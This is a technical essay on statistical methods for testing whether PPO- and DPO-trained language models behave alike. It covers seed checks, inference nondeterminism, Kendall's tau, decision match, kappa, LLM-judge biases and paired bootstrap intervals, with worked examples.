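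The fix is incomplete. The main results still show deviations of 0.0 at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, where the repeated runs are effectively single runs. At 3 billion, the corrected DPO run with seed 42 is listed at 16.45%, the same score as before the fix, so it may be the old run. In the comparison of 20 DPO variants, twelve ended with byte-identical losses across five seeds, yet the results table lists a spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points for every variant. Li doesn't explain how runs that look identical could score so differently, so those spreads are a poor guide to seed variance.

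Such a fault is easy to catch early:

- Log the identifiers of the first few hundred training examples in each run. Different seeds should give different orders.
- Compare the training loss after a few dozen steps, to the last digit. Two different runs will almost never match.
- Compute a hash of the final weights. If two seeds give the same hash, they gave the same model.
- Train twice with the same seed. If those runs differ too, something other than the seed is adding randomness.

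Final scores are a weaker check because different models can get the same score. Li's DPO and supervised fine-tuning models at 0.5 billion parameters both scored 33.97%, despite their different training objectives. A deviation of exactly zero is still a reason to inspect the weights.

### Randomness when the models answer

A model with fixed weights may still answer the same prompt differently each time. The obvious reason is sampling. At a temperature above zero, the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so a single response per prompt is a noisy measurement. Wang found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers per question cut the standard error of a typical comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. Fixing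 the sampling seed cannot replace this averaging, because two different models will produce different texts from the same random numbers.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, does not remove all randomness. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines (2025) asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

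The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a sum. That order depends partly on how many requests the software is processing together, which on a shared server varies with other users' activity. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that token may differ. With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though generation took about 60% longer in a speed test on a smaller model.

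The number format also matters. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across these setups, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a 500-question maths test diverged at some point in BF16, a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format. Accuracy varied less than the text, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point in BF16, though this rose to 9 points on a test of only 30 problems.

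In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. For one 3-billion-parameter model, 19% of GSM8K answers changed between right and wrong. If a team served its PPO model in one format and its DPO model in the other, almost a fifth of its prompts could become discordant because of the format alone. On programming problems, the same model produced identical text in only 26% of cases, but the pass or fail result matched in 98%.

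The team can measure this background variation by running one model twice and comparing the answers as if they came from two models. The two runs should differ in the same ways as the runs in the real comparison, such as in server load or hardware. If the judge prefers a different side on 12% of prompts between two runs of one model, and on 14% between the PPO and DPO models, most of the disagreement would occur even if the training method were the same. The team can then sample more responses per prompt, or use deterministic software and the same number format for both models.

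Margins need less of this care because they are computed on fixed responses, without sampling. Rounding still affects the log-probabilities, but with β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in one of them changes the margin by only 0.01. An error of that size can flip a decision only when the margin is within 0.01 of zero.

For PPO, inference noise also affects training. The software that generates the policy's responses often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the weights. In a Thinking Machines experiment with a related reinforcement learning setup, the reward collapsed partway through training unless they corrected or removed this mismatch. Two PPO runs with the same seed may therefore produce different models, while two DPO runs on deterministic software should match exactly.

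## Comparing margins: Kendall's tau and decision match

The team can use a set of held-out preference pairs to compute a list of margins for each trained model, then compare the lists. Kendall's tau compares the order of the margins, and decision match compares their signs. Gaikwad set thresholds of 0.99 for Kendall's tau and 99.5% for decision match. Under simple assumptions, these thresholds are equivalent, and they are so high that two runs of a single method might not meet them.

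### Which scores to use

A PPO run yields margins from both its reward model and its policy, but the team will ship only the policy. The main comparison should therefore use the implicit rewards of the two policies, computed with the same reference model.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, sums the implicit reward over tokens and omits β. Omitting β is harmless here because multiplying every margin by the same positive number changes neither its sign nor its rank. Dividing each response's reward by its number of tokens can change both. Suppose training raised the log-probability of a 200-token preferred response by 6 and that of a 50-token alternative by 4. The preferred response's total gain is larger by 2, but its gain per token is only 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the alternative, so averaging reverses the sign of the margin.

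Leaving out the reference model also changes the result. Yang and colleagues show that as β grows large, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, reference gap − policy gap), where a gap is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the worse one. If the reference model favours the worse response, this limit can be zero even when the policy also favours that response. A team that took implicit margins from one model and raw log-probabilities from the other would count such pairs as disagreements even if the two policies were identical.

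Comparing PPO's reward model with DPO's implicit reward is a less obvious mismatch. It leaves the PPO policy untested, and Razin and colleagues found that the two kinds of scorer can generalise very differently. On *RMGAP*, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters averages 55.4, while the separate reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward averages 61.9. The two models also differ in training data, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the kind of scorer alone.

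Within the PPO run, comparing the policy's implicit margins with the reward model's margins is more informative. The two are equal at the RLHF optimum, so a low tau between them means that PPO stopped well short of that optimum.

Implicit rewards are calculated from log-probability differences, which can be huge even for tokens that both models are very unlikely to write, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. If one model gives a token a probability of one in ten million and the other one in a billion, the difference is 4.6. They therefore multiply each difference by the average of the two probabilities. To test this, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority, and the weighted score picked out those words better than the other scores they tried. The weighted score is no longer the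 implicit reward, so it can't replace it in a test of PPO against DPO. But the team running that test can add a second set of pairs, made of responses that its own policies wrote, and check whether the agreement is similar there.

### Calculating tau

Tau compares items two at a time. Here an item is a preference pair with its margin, so an "item pair" is two preference pairs. An item pair is concordant if both models give the larger margin to the same item, and discordant if they give it to different items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 item pairs, and the simplest version of tau is

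tau-a = (concordant − discordant) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here are invented margins for four preference pairs:

| Preference pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| DPO policy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Both policies rank pair 3 highest and pair 4 lowest, and they differ only in the order of pairs 1 and 2. Five of the six item pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau-a is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

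Suppose the DPO policy had given pairs 1 and 2 the same margin, 0.25. That item pair would be neither concordant nor discordant, and tau-a would be 5/6, or 0.83. With a tie in only one list, tau-a can never reach 1. A second version allows for this:

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of item pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each list. In the example, tau-b is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses tau-b to compare rankings of language models, because two models can be equally good.

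Rounding creates exact ties between margins. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) lists the scores that public reward models give to single words. One model's lowest scores differ by multiples of 0.0625, the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers in this range, and several words share the score −9.5. Computing the scores in 32-bit format avoids most such ties.

A standard error for tau comes from the items themselves. For each item, take the share of other items with which it is concordant minus the share with which it is discordant. The average of these values is tau-a, and

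standard error ≈ 2 × (standard deviation of the item values) / √n

In the example, the item values are 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1, which gives a standard error of 0.38, so four pairs give almost no information about tau. With 1,000 pairs, a tau near 0.99 and normally distributed margins, the standard error would be about 0.0004.

The formula assumes that the preference pairs are independent. If several pairs share a prompt, the team should use a bootstrap instead. Each round draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs for each one, and recomputes tau. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the tau values is the interval. Hariri and colleagues compared two resampling schemes with a simulation that could generate unlimited fresh data, and both schemes closely reproduced the average tau.

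The bootstrap requires tau-b, even if the original margins have no ties. A resample contains some items more than once, and the copies tie with each other. With 1,000 items, about 0.1% of the item pairs are copies, which lowers tau-a from 0.990 to 0.989. Even this small bias can decide whether the models pass. Tau-b leaves the copies out of the calculation. Either interval covers only the choice of pairs, so the variation between training runs has to be estimated from the same-method control.

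### How the two measures come apart

Lowering all the PPO margins in the table, (0.1, 0.5, 1.2, −0.3), by 0.4 gives (−0.3, 0.1, 0.8, −0.7). The order is unchanged, so tau is 1, but the first pair's margin has changed sign, so the decision match is 3 out of 4.

A team can cause this kind of shift by accident when it standardises margins. The four margins average 0.375, so subtracting the mean would flip the first pair too. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing responses. That is safe because any constant added to the scores cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Applying the same rescaling to margins would move the zero point and change decisions.

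Two models can also make the same decision on every pair and have a tau of −1. This happens if one model's margins on four pairs are (1, 2, 3, 4) and the other's are (4, 3, 2, 1). Every margin is positive, so the decisions match, but the two sets of margins rank the pairs in opposite orders.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues found a milder form of this in trained models. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), they gave DPO extra information about which of two preferences is stronger. Their training loss pushes the stronger preference's margin above the weaker one's. The "iterative" variant uses every preference equally often in the stronger role, while the "random" variant draws its comparisons at random, so strong preferences take that role more often. Each result below is an average over six seeds of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

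| Method | Preference accuracy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| Iterative variant | 80.0% | 0.245 | 0.366 |
| Random variant | 71.1% | 0.364 | 0.369 |

Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model prefers the labelled winner. The correlations compare the model's margins with the differences between the scores that other language models gave the two responses. Pearson's correlation measures how close this relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's uses only the ranks of the values.

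The iterative variant had by far the best accuracy and the worst Pearson correlation. It classified more of the weak preferences correctly and fewer of the strong ones. With a larger reward model as judge, its responses beat those of ordinary DPO 57.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the random variant. The extra accuracy may have little to do with learning preference strength, because accuracy rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with random ones.

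These accuracies also limit the decision match. The two variants' accuracies differ by 8.9 percentage points, so the variants must choose different responses on at least 8.9% of pairs. Equal accuracies barely limit it. Ordinary DPO and the random variant are both right about 71% of the time, but their decision match could be anywhere between 42% and almost 100%, depending on how many of their mistakes they share.

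*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a similar disagreement between the two measures on a different task, in which tau compares a reward model's ranking of language models with the human ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B chose the response people preferred in only 56.6% of cases, but its ranking had a tau of 0.84. InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the preferred response more often, in 62.1% of cases, but its tau was only 0.57.

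Neither tau nor decision match detects a difference in scale. If every DPO margin were half the corresponding PPO margin, tau would be 1 and the decision match 100%. But halving a reward model's margins has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. Both keep the policy closer to the reference.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* that such differences arise in practice. They trained reward models on preferences with graded strengths, and in some runs they shuffled the strengths among the pairs. With the standard Bradley-Terry loss, the average margin was about 90% of an ordinary reward model's when each strength stayed with its own pair, and 82% after shuffling. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in both cases. The team comparing the two training methods should therefore report the ratio of the two models' average absolute margins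 alongside tau and decision match.

### How the choice of pairs affects the result

Most researchers calculate the margin by subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. Swapping the two responses in a pair flips the sign of both models' margins, so decision match stays the same, but tau can change a great deal. In the example with (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1), swapping the responses in the second and fourth pairs gives (1, −2, 3, −4) and (4, −3, 2, −1). This changes tau from −1 to 0.33, even though the models and responses are the same.

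Subtracting rejected from preferred is still a sensible convention, since the order is already set in the data. Tau then measures whether the models agree on which pairs most clearly favour the labelled winner. The team has to use the same order in every comparison, including the control.

Pooling different kinds of prompts can inflate tau. Suppose a test set is half chat and half programming, and both models give every programming pair a larger margin than any chat pair. Even if the two models' rankings are unrelated within each half, the pooled tau is about 0.5, because about half of all comparisons are between a chat pair and a programming pair, and all of those are concordant. With ten equally large groups separated this way, tau would be about 0.9. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, warns about the same problem when it correlates success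 rates across tasks.

Pooling can also hide agreement. If two models rank the margins identically within each source of prompts, but one model's margins are ten times smaller on programming, tau is 1 within each source and lower overall. The team should report tau for each source beside the pooled value.

Collecting many responses to each prompt avoids both problems. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares reward models by having them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. Tau then compares two models' scores for responses to a single prompt, and the order of subtraction no longer matters. Two models make the same decision on a pair exactly when they rank its responses in the same order, so without ties the decision match over a prompt's 4,950 pairs is (1 + tau)/2. Heineman and colleagues note the same relation for their measure of how often small and large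 models agree on which of two training datasets is better. The relation is not guaranteed for margins from separate prompts, as the example with a tau of −1 shows.

Near-ties are the main source of mismatches. If a margin moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the model's predicted chance that the preferred response wins falls only from 50.25% to 49.75%, but decision match counts this as a full disagreement. When two models' margins are normally distributed around zero and the models differ on 0.5% of decisions, nearly all the mismatches come from the 2% of pairs closest to zero. The same two models can therefore pass easily on a test set of clear-cut pairs and fail on one with many near-ties.

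Tau is also sensitive to close items. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a reward model that scores a robot's progress from camera images. The model correctly ordered more than 80% of image pairs whose true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. The paper computes tau on consecutive images from one recording, which is a harder test because neighbouring images have similar rewards. Tau also differed widely between recordings of expert and random behaviour, although the model had trained on both.

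The team should break down decision match by margin size and list the mismatches with the largest margins, so that it can read the responses when a margin changes from, say, 3 to −3. It can exclude near-ties if it sets the cut-off in advance, using a model that is not part of the comparison. It should also check that neither model produces tiny margins everywhere, because *Mind the Gap* proves that a neural network can appear perfect on losses like DPO's and still rank responses wrongly, by making the score differences vanishingly small.

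### Why the two thresholds are one condition

Suppose the margins of two models are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ. We pick two preference pairs at random and, for each model, subtract the second pair's margin from the first's. The two differences are also jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ. The two preference pairs are concordant when the differences have the same sign.

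For two such numbers, the chance of having the same sign depends only on ρ. It is therefore the same for the differences as for the original margins, where it equals the expected decision match. Since tau is the concordant share minus the discordant share, or twice the concordant share minus one,

expected decision match = (1 + tau) / 2

A tau of 0.99 thus corresponds to a decision match of 99.5%. Apart from sampling error, a model pair that passes one of Gaikwad's thresholds should pass the other, so passing both adds little evidence beyond passing one.

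For normal margins, tau also determines the correlation, through ρ = sin(π × tau / 2). The last column below uses this correlation to give the size of the noise in each model's margins, relative to the standard deviation of the margins the models share. This assumes that both models have the same underlying margins and that each adds independent noise.

| Tau | Expected decision match | Correlation | Noise in each model |
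|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.951 | 23% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 0.988 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 0.997 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 0.9999 | 1.1% |
| 0.999 | 99.95% | 0.999999 | 0.1% |

Noise of about 1% is enough to lower tau to the pass threshold, and rounding alone could produce that much. Suppose β is 0.1, the margins have a spread of 1, and each policy's two log-probabilities have independent errors of 0.1. Tau between two otherwise identical policies would then be about 0.987, which fails the test.

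In practice, margins computed as preferred minus rejected are rarely centred on zero, because trained models usually favour the labelled winner. Fewer pairs then lie near zero, so the decision match is higher. If both models are right on 90% of pairs, a tau of 0.99 goes with a match of about 99.8%. A constant offset between the models can lower the match without changing tau. If two models have identical margins centred on zero, lowering all of one model's margins by 1.25% of their spread reduces the match to 99.5% but leaves tau at 1. A decision match clearly below (1 + tau)/2 is therefore a reason to look for an offset.

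### How many pairs decision match needs

Each preference pair gives either a match or a mismatch, so an exact binomial interval applies if the pairs are independent. Suppose two models differ on 3 of 1,000 pairs. If the true mismatch rate were 0.77%, 3 or fewer mismatches would occur only 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower bound on decision match is therefore about 99.2%, so an observed match of 99.7% does not establish a true match of at least 99.5%.

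Establishing a match rate of at least 99.5% from an observed 99.7% would take roughly 3,700 pairs. At that size, 99.7% means 11 mismatches, and the upper limit on the mismatch rate is 0.49%. A team planning its test needs more pairs, because chance could easily produce a 12th or 13th mismatch. If the true match rate is 99.7%, 3,700 pairs give only a slightly better than even chance of establishing 99.5%, while about 7,000 give a chance above 80%. With no mismatches, 600 pairs would be enough.

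When several pairs share a prompt, the binomial interval is too narrow, so the team should bootstrap by resampling prompts, as for tau. But the bootstrap fails when mismatches are very rare. If the data contain none, every resample also contains none, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

Tau gives a much more precise estimate of decision match than counting mismatches does, because it uses the size of every margin. With 1,000 pairs, normal margins and a tau near 0.99, the standard error is 0.02 points of decision match using tau and 0.22 points using the count. That precision depends on the normal model being right near zero, where the mismatches occur, so tau can't replace the count.

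### Agreement beyond chance

Two models that are usually right will agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the models prefer the labelled winner on shares a and b of the pairs, then

chance match = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

kappa = (decision match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose both models are right on 900 of 1,000 pairs and their decision match is 90%. The match expected by chance is 82%, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Each model makes 100 mistakes, and they share 50 of them, compared with 10 expected by chance.

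Like tau, kappa depends on the order of subtraction. If the team had put the responses in random order, each model would choose the first response about half the time, the chance match would be 50%, and kappa would be 0.80 for the same decisions. Both values are correct, but only 0.44 measures whether the models make the same mistakes. Under the normal model above, kappa for random order equals tau, since both are twice the decision match minus one.

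Kappa becomes unstable when almost all decisions go the same way. If two models are each right 99% of the time and their decisions match 99.7% of the time, kappa is 0.85, and a few more mismatches would lower it sharply. Publishing the four counts behind kappa is safer: both models right, both wrong, only the first right, and only the second right.

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports kappa, Spearman's correlation and tau-b for language models that rate how far tasks can be automated. Reporting kappa with the rank correlations is useful because a rater who gives everything higher marks has a lower kappa with the others but the same rank correlations. Similarly, an offset between two models' margins lowers decision match but doesn't change tau.

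### How closely reward models agree in practice

Published comparisons suggest that reward models agree much less closely than a tau of 0.99 would require. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* used ten leading public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tau was positive for every pair of models, but the rankings differed substantially. Models that shared a developer or a base model, or were similar in size, tended to rank the tokens more similarly. Their score scales also differed widely, with averages from −30 to 17. Most tokens are not sensible answers, though, so these comparisons largely measure how similarly the models rank bad answers.

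Some of the disagreement comes from the base model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. The Llama-based models still gave higher scores to words about achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". A control that mixes base models would therefore make a difference between training methods look small by comparison.

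Agreement is higher between runs that share a base model, but still limited. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same best response out of four on a helpfulness dataset 79% of the time, compared with 65% for models from different pretraining runs. With eight responses, the figures were 70% and 51%.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) ran the closest thing to a same-method control for margins in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They trained ten reward models, which score responses on a scale from 1 to 20, on the same data with the same hyperparameters. For every input, they measured how much the ten models varied in the score of the preferred response and in the margin.

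| Dataset | Variance of score (mean) | Variance of margin (mean) | Variance of margin (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the errors in the two responses' scores were independent and equally large, the margin would vary about twice as much as a single score. It varied much less, so much of the variation in scores came from offsets that cancel in the margin.

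The remaining variation is still far too large for a tau of 0.99 on chat. The median variance on chat corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The margins would need a spread of more than 100 points for noise of that size to be only 1.1% of it, and no margin on this scale can exceed 19. With a spread of 5 points, the normal model predicts a tau of about 0.8 between two of these identically trained reward models. On reasoning, the necessary spread would be about 9 points, which is at least possible.

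This estimate is rough, because the noise varies a lot between inputs and the margins may not be normal. It also concerns reward models, and implicit rewards may be more or less stable. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the chat figure to be near 0.99.

### Reading tau against the control

The team can't interpret a fixed threshold until it knows how well two runs of the same method agree. If those runs reach only 0.8, a replacement method shouldn't have to reach 0.99.

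The two methods may also differ in how noisy they are. Suppose the average tau is 0.90 between PPO runs and 0.96 between DPO runs. A PPO model contains more noise than a DPO model, so a mixed pair should fall between the two values even if the methods learn the same margins. The expected value comes from an old rule in psychological testing, which multiplies the two correlations and takes the square root:

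expected mixed correlation = √(ρ between PPO runs × ρ between DPO runs)

The two correlations are 0.988 and 0.998, which gives an expected correlation of 0.993, or a tau of about 0.92. If the mixed pairs average a tau of 0.92, noise between runs explains all of the disagreement, even though every comparison in the experiment fails the 0.99 threshold. If they average 0.88, which corresponds to an observed correlation of 0.982, the methods differ systematically. Dividing 0.982 by 0.993 then gives an estimated correlation without noise of 0.989, or a tau of about 0.91.

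The team can treat decision match the same way, comparing mismatches in mixed pairs with those in same-method pairs, source by source. It should set its tolerance as a drop below the value expected for mixed pairs. With only three runs of each method, these averages are uncertain, and one odd run affects two of the three comparisons within its method. Repeating the calculation with each run left out in turn shows whether a gap between the methods depends on a single run.

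## Comparing win rates with bootstrap intervals

Margins measure how two models score existing responses. Win rates compare the responses the models generate, which are closer to what users will see. Bootstrapping over prompts gives an interval for the win rate, but the interval doesn't account for bias in the judge, so a narrow interval is useful only if the judge treats both models alike.

### A common baseline or head to head

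In the baseline design, the judge compares each model's response with a fixed response to the same prompt, perhaps from the model before preference training. The team then looks at the difference between the PPO and DPO win rates. In the head-to-head design, the judge compares the PPO and DPO responses directly, and two equally good models should each win half the time.

When there are many runs, judging each one against a shared baseline takes fewer sets of verdicts than judging every pair directly. With three runs of each method, it takes six instead of fifteen. With a baseline, we can also tell whether both models got worse, which we can't learn from a head-to-head comparison. But two responses count as equal whenever both beat the baseline, even if one is much better.

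The strength of the baseline therefore matters. Suppose model A would beat model B 52% of the time head to head. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's win rate is 2 points higher than B's against a baseline that B beats half the time, but only 0.7 points higher against one that B beats 90% of the time. A tolerance of 2 points allows a much larger difference between the models when the baseline is weak.

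Head-to-head verdicts can pick up smaller differences in quality, but a 50% result may mean that PPO wins on programming and DPO wins on chat. The team should therefore break the result down by type of prompt. The two designs can also disagree, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) lists such non-transitive verdicts among the known faults of language-model judges. The team should choose its main design in advance.

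Whichever design it uses, the team needs an interval for the difference between the two models. Wang points out that separate error bars for each model's result against a baseline are a poor substitute, because two similar models can differ far more from the baseline than from each other.

### Position, length and ties

A judge that favours the first response it reads will give PPO an unearned lead if PPO's response always comes first. The usual remedy is to get a verdict in each order and average the two. Repeating the comparison in the same order won't expose this bias because, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out, a judge that always chose the first response would agree with itself perfectly.

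The size of this bias depends on the judge, and some of the evidence is hard to interpret. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of the 29 pairs. But the order of the responses was randomized in each trial, and the paper uses the label "A" both for the first position and, when it counts changed verdicts, apparently for a particular response. These two meanings are incompatible, so at least one of the results needs another explanation.

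Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for a judge's bias toward longer ones. If the DPO model writes longer answers and the judge has this bias, a real advantage for the PPO model could look like a tie. Some benchmarks offer a "style control" that estimates the effect of length and formatting and removes it. The adjusted win rate estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style. Users will still receive the longer answers, so the team should report both the raw and adjusted win rates, along with each model's average response length.

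Ties also need a scoring rule. *ActReview* (2026) gives each item 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then averages. With 10 wins, 5 losses and 85 ties, this gives 52.5%. Dropping the ties gives 66.7%, which makes two nearly identical models look very different. Forbidding ties is no better, because the judge then has to pick a winner even when the responses are equal. When Yagubyan's judges scored each response separately, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale, but the same judges often named a winner when they compared the responses directly.

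The judge's instructions can change the number of ties considerably. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' fixed responses to 500 difficult prompts. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, and dropping several related instructions, raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowered one model's average score by 4.1 points. The judge and its instructions should therefore stay the same throughout a comparison.

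### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Yorke also ran the standard instructions three times unchanged, at temperature zero and with every prompt judged in both orders. The average score moved by about a point, from 52.8 to 54.0 and then 53.5. Results on individual prompts were much less stable. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Most of these changes cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

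A rerun changed the judge's verdict on 43% of the prompts it had called tied, but on only about 5% of those where it had a strong preference. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that close comparisons like these ties matter least for ranking models. That is less reassuring when testing whether two models are functionally identical, because most of the comparisons may be close.

With a judge this noisy, two models that wrote identical text could get different outcomes on about a fifth of the prompts. The team can measure this noise by judging the same responses twice, separately from the check that uses newly generated responses. If the noise is large, the team can average several verdicts per prompt. Averaging is better than a majority vote, which turns a 6–4 split into a full win and so changes the quantity being estimated.

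A stable average also doesn't show that another judge would agree on individual outcomes. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38% of outcomes changed, but the average moved by 0.2 points. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead changed 35% of outcomes and lowered the average by 4 points.

### A judge that helped to train one model

A reward model avoids most of this randomness, since it gives the same response the same score apart from rounding. But it is a bad judge if it was also used for PPO training, as may have been the case in Gaikwad's test.

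This happens because PPO trains the model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses is a simpler form of optimisation that shows how large the effect can be. If each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error with the same variance, the chosen response will score about 2.5 standard deviations of true quality above average. Half of that is error, so a judge that uses the same scores would report twice the true improvement of about 1.25.

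DPO learns from the same preference pairs but never optimises against that reward model's errors, so its win rate isn't inflated in the same way. A tie under this judge could therefore mean that the PPO model is worse. Retraining the reward model with another seed removes only part of the bias, because errors from the data or the base model remain. A better judge would use a different base model and different training data, and the team should check a sample of its verdicts against human ones.

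### Correcting judged results

A judge can distort a comparison even without favouring either model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this using two error rates, which they estimate from a sample with human labels. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people would say that the model wins. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge recognises such a win, and q₀ the chance that it recognises a loss. Then

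judged win rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (judged win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true win rate of 50% appears as 60% and a true 55% appears as 63%, so a 5-point difference shrinks to 3 points. An error-prone judge makes two models look more alike, even if it errs at the same rates on both. A tolerance of 2 points in human preference would have to be 1.2 points in this judge's verdicts.

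The correction needs many human labels. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses. It reduced the bias for all six models they examined, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide for a 2-point tolerance. For all seven judges they tried on this data, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge.

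Using one set of error rates for both models is cheaper but risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was available. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, were:

| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
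|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

The judge was much better at grading Qwen's biology answers than Gemma's, and the shared correction amplified that imbalance. In maths, where the models were practically tied, the 95% interval from the raw verdicts ran from −7.8 to −1.6 and excluded the true value. More questions would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

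The last column uses PPI++, which starts with each model's average human label and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on the whole test and its average on the labelled items. PPI++ did well in maths, but its biology interval still did not contain the true difference.

These were correctness grades for models from different developers. Judge errors may be more similar for PPO and DPO models that share a base model, but the team has to check this by collecting human labels for both. If the judge's error rates clearly differ between the two models, a narrow interval around the raw difference does not justify calling the models the same.

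### The paired bootstrap step by step

Once it has the verdicts, the team can compute an interval for the difference in win rate as follows:

1. For each prompt, record both models' outcomes against the baseline, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
2. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
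3. Whenever a prompt is drawn, take both models' outcomes on it.
4. Compute PPO's average outcome minus DPO's in this resample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times and sort the differences.
6. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval.

A head-to-head test has only one outcome per prompt, so the team resamples those outcomes and recomputes the win rate.

In an invented example with 1,170 prompts and no ties, both models win on 570 prompts, both lose on 571, PPO alone wins on 16, and DPO alone wins on 13. The win rates are 50.1% for PPO and 49.8% for DPO. The difference is about 0.3 points, with a bootstrap interval of about −0.6 to +1.2 points. These match the figures Gaikwad reports.

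The lower limit is roughly the 25th smallest of 1,000 differences, so it depends on a few extreme resamples. In this example, rerunning the bootstrap with new random numbers would rarely move either limit by more than 0.1 points. With 10,000 resamples, the random error is about a third as large. The extra resamples take very little computation and are worthwhile if a limit is close to the tolerance. They do not narrow the interval itself, because they contain no new prompts.

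The bootstrap isn't the only option. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers it unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, where a normal interval is enough:

difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the per-prompt differences) / √n

In the example, this also gives about ±0.9 points. The bootstrap is more useful when the calculation is complicated, for instance when the team has to refit a style adjustment on each resample.

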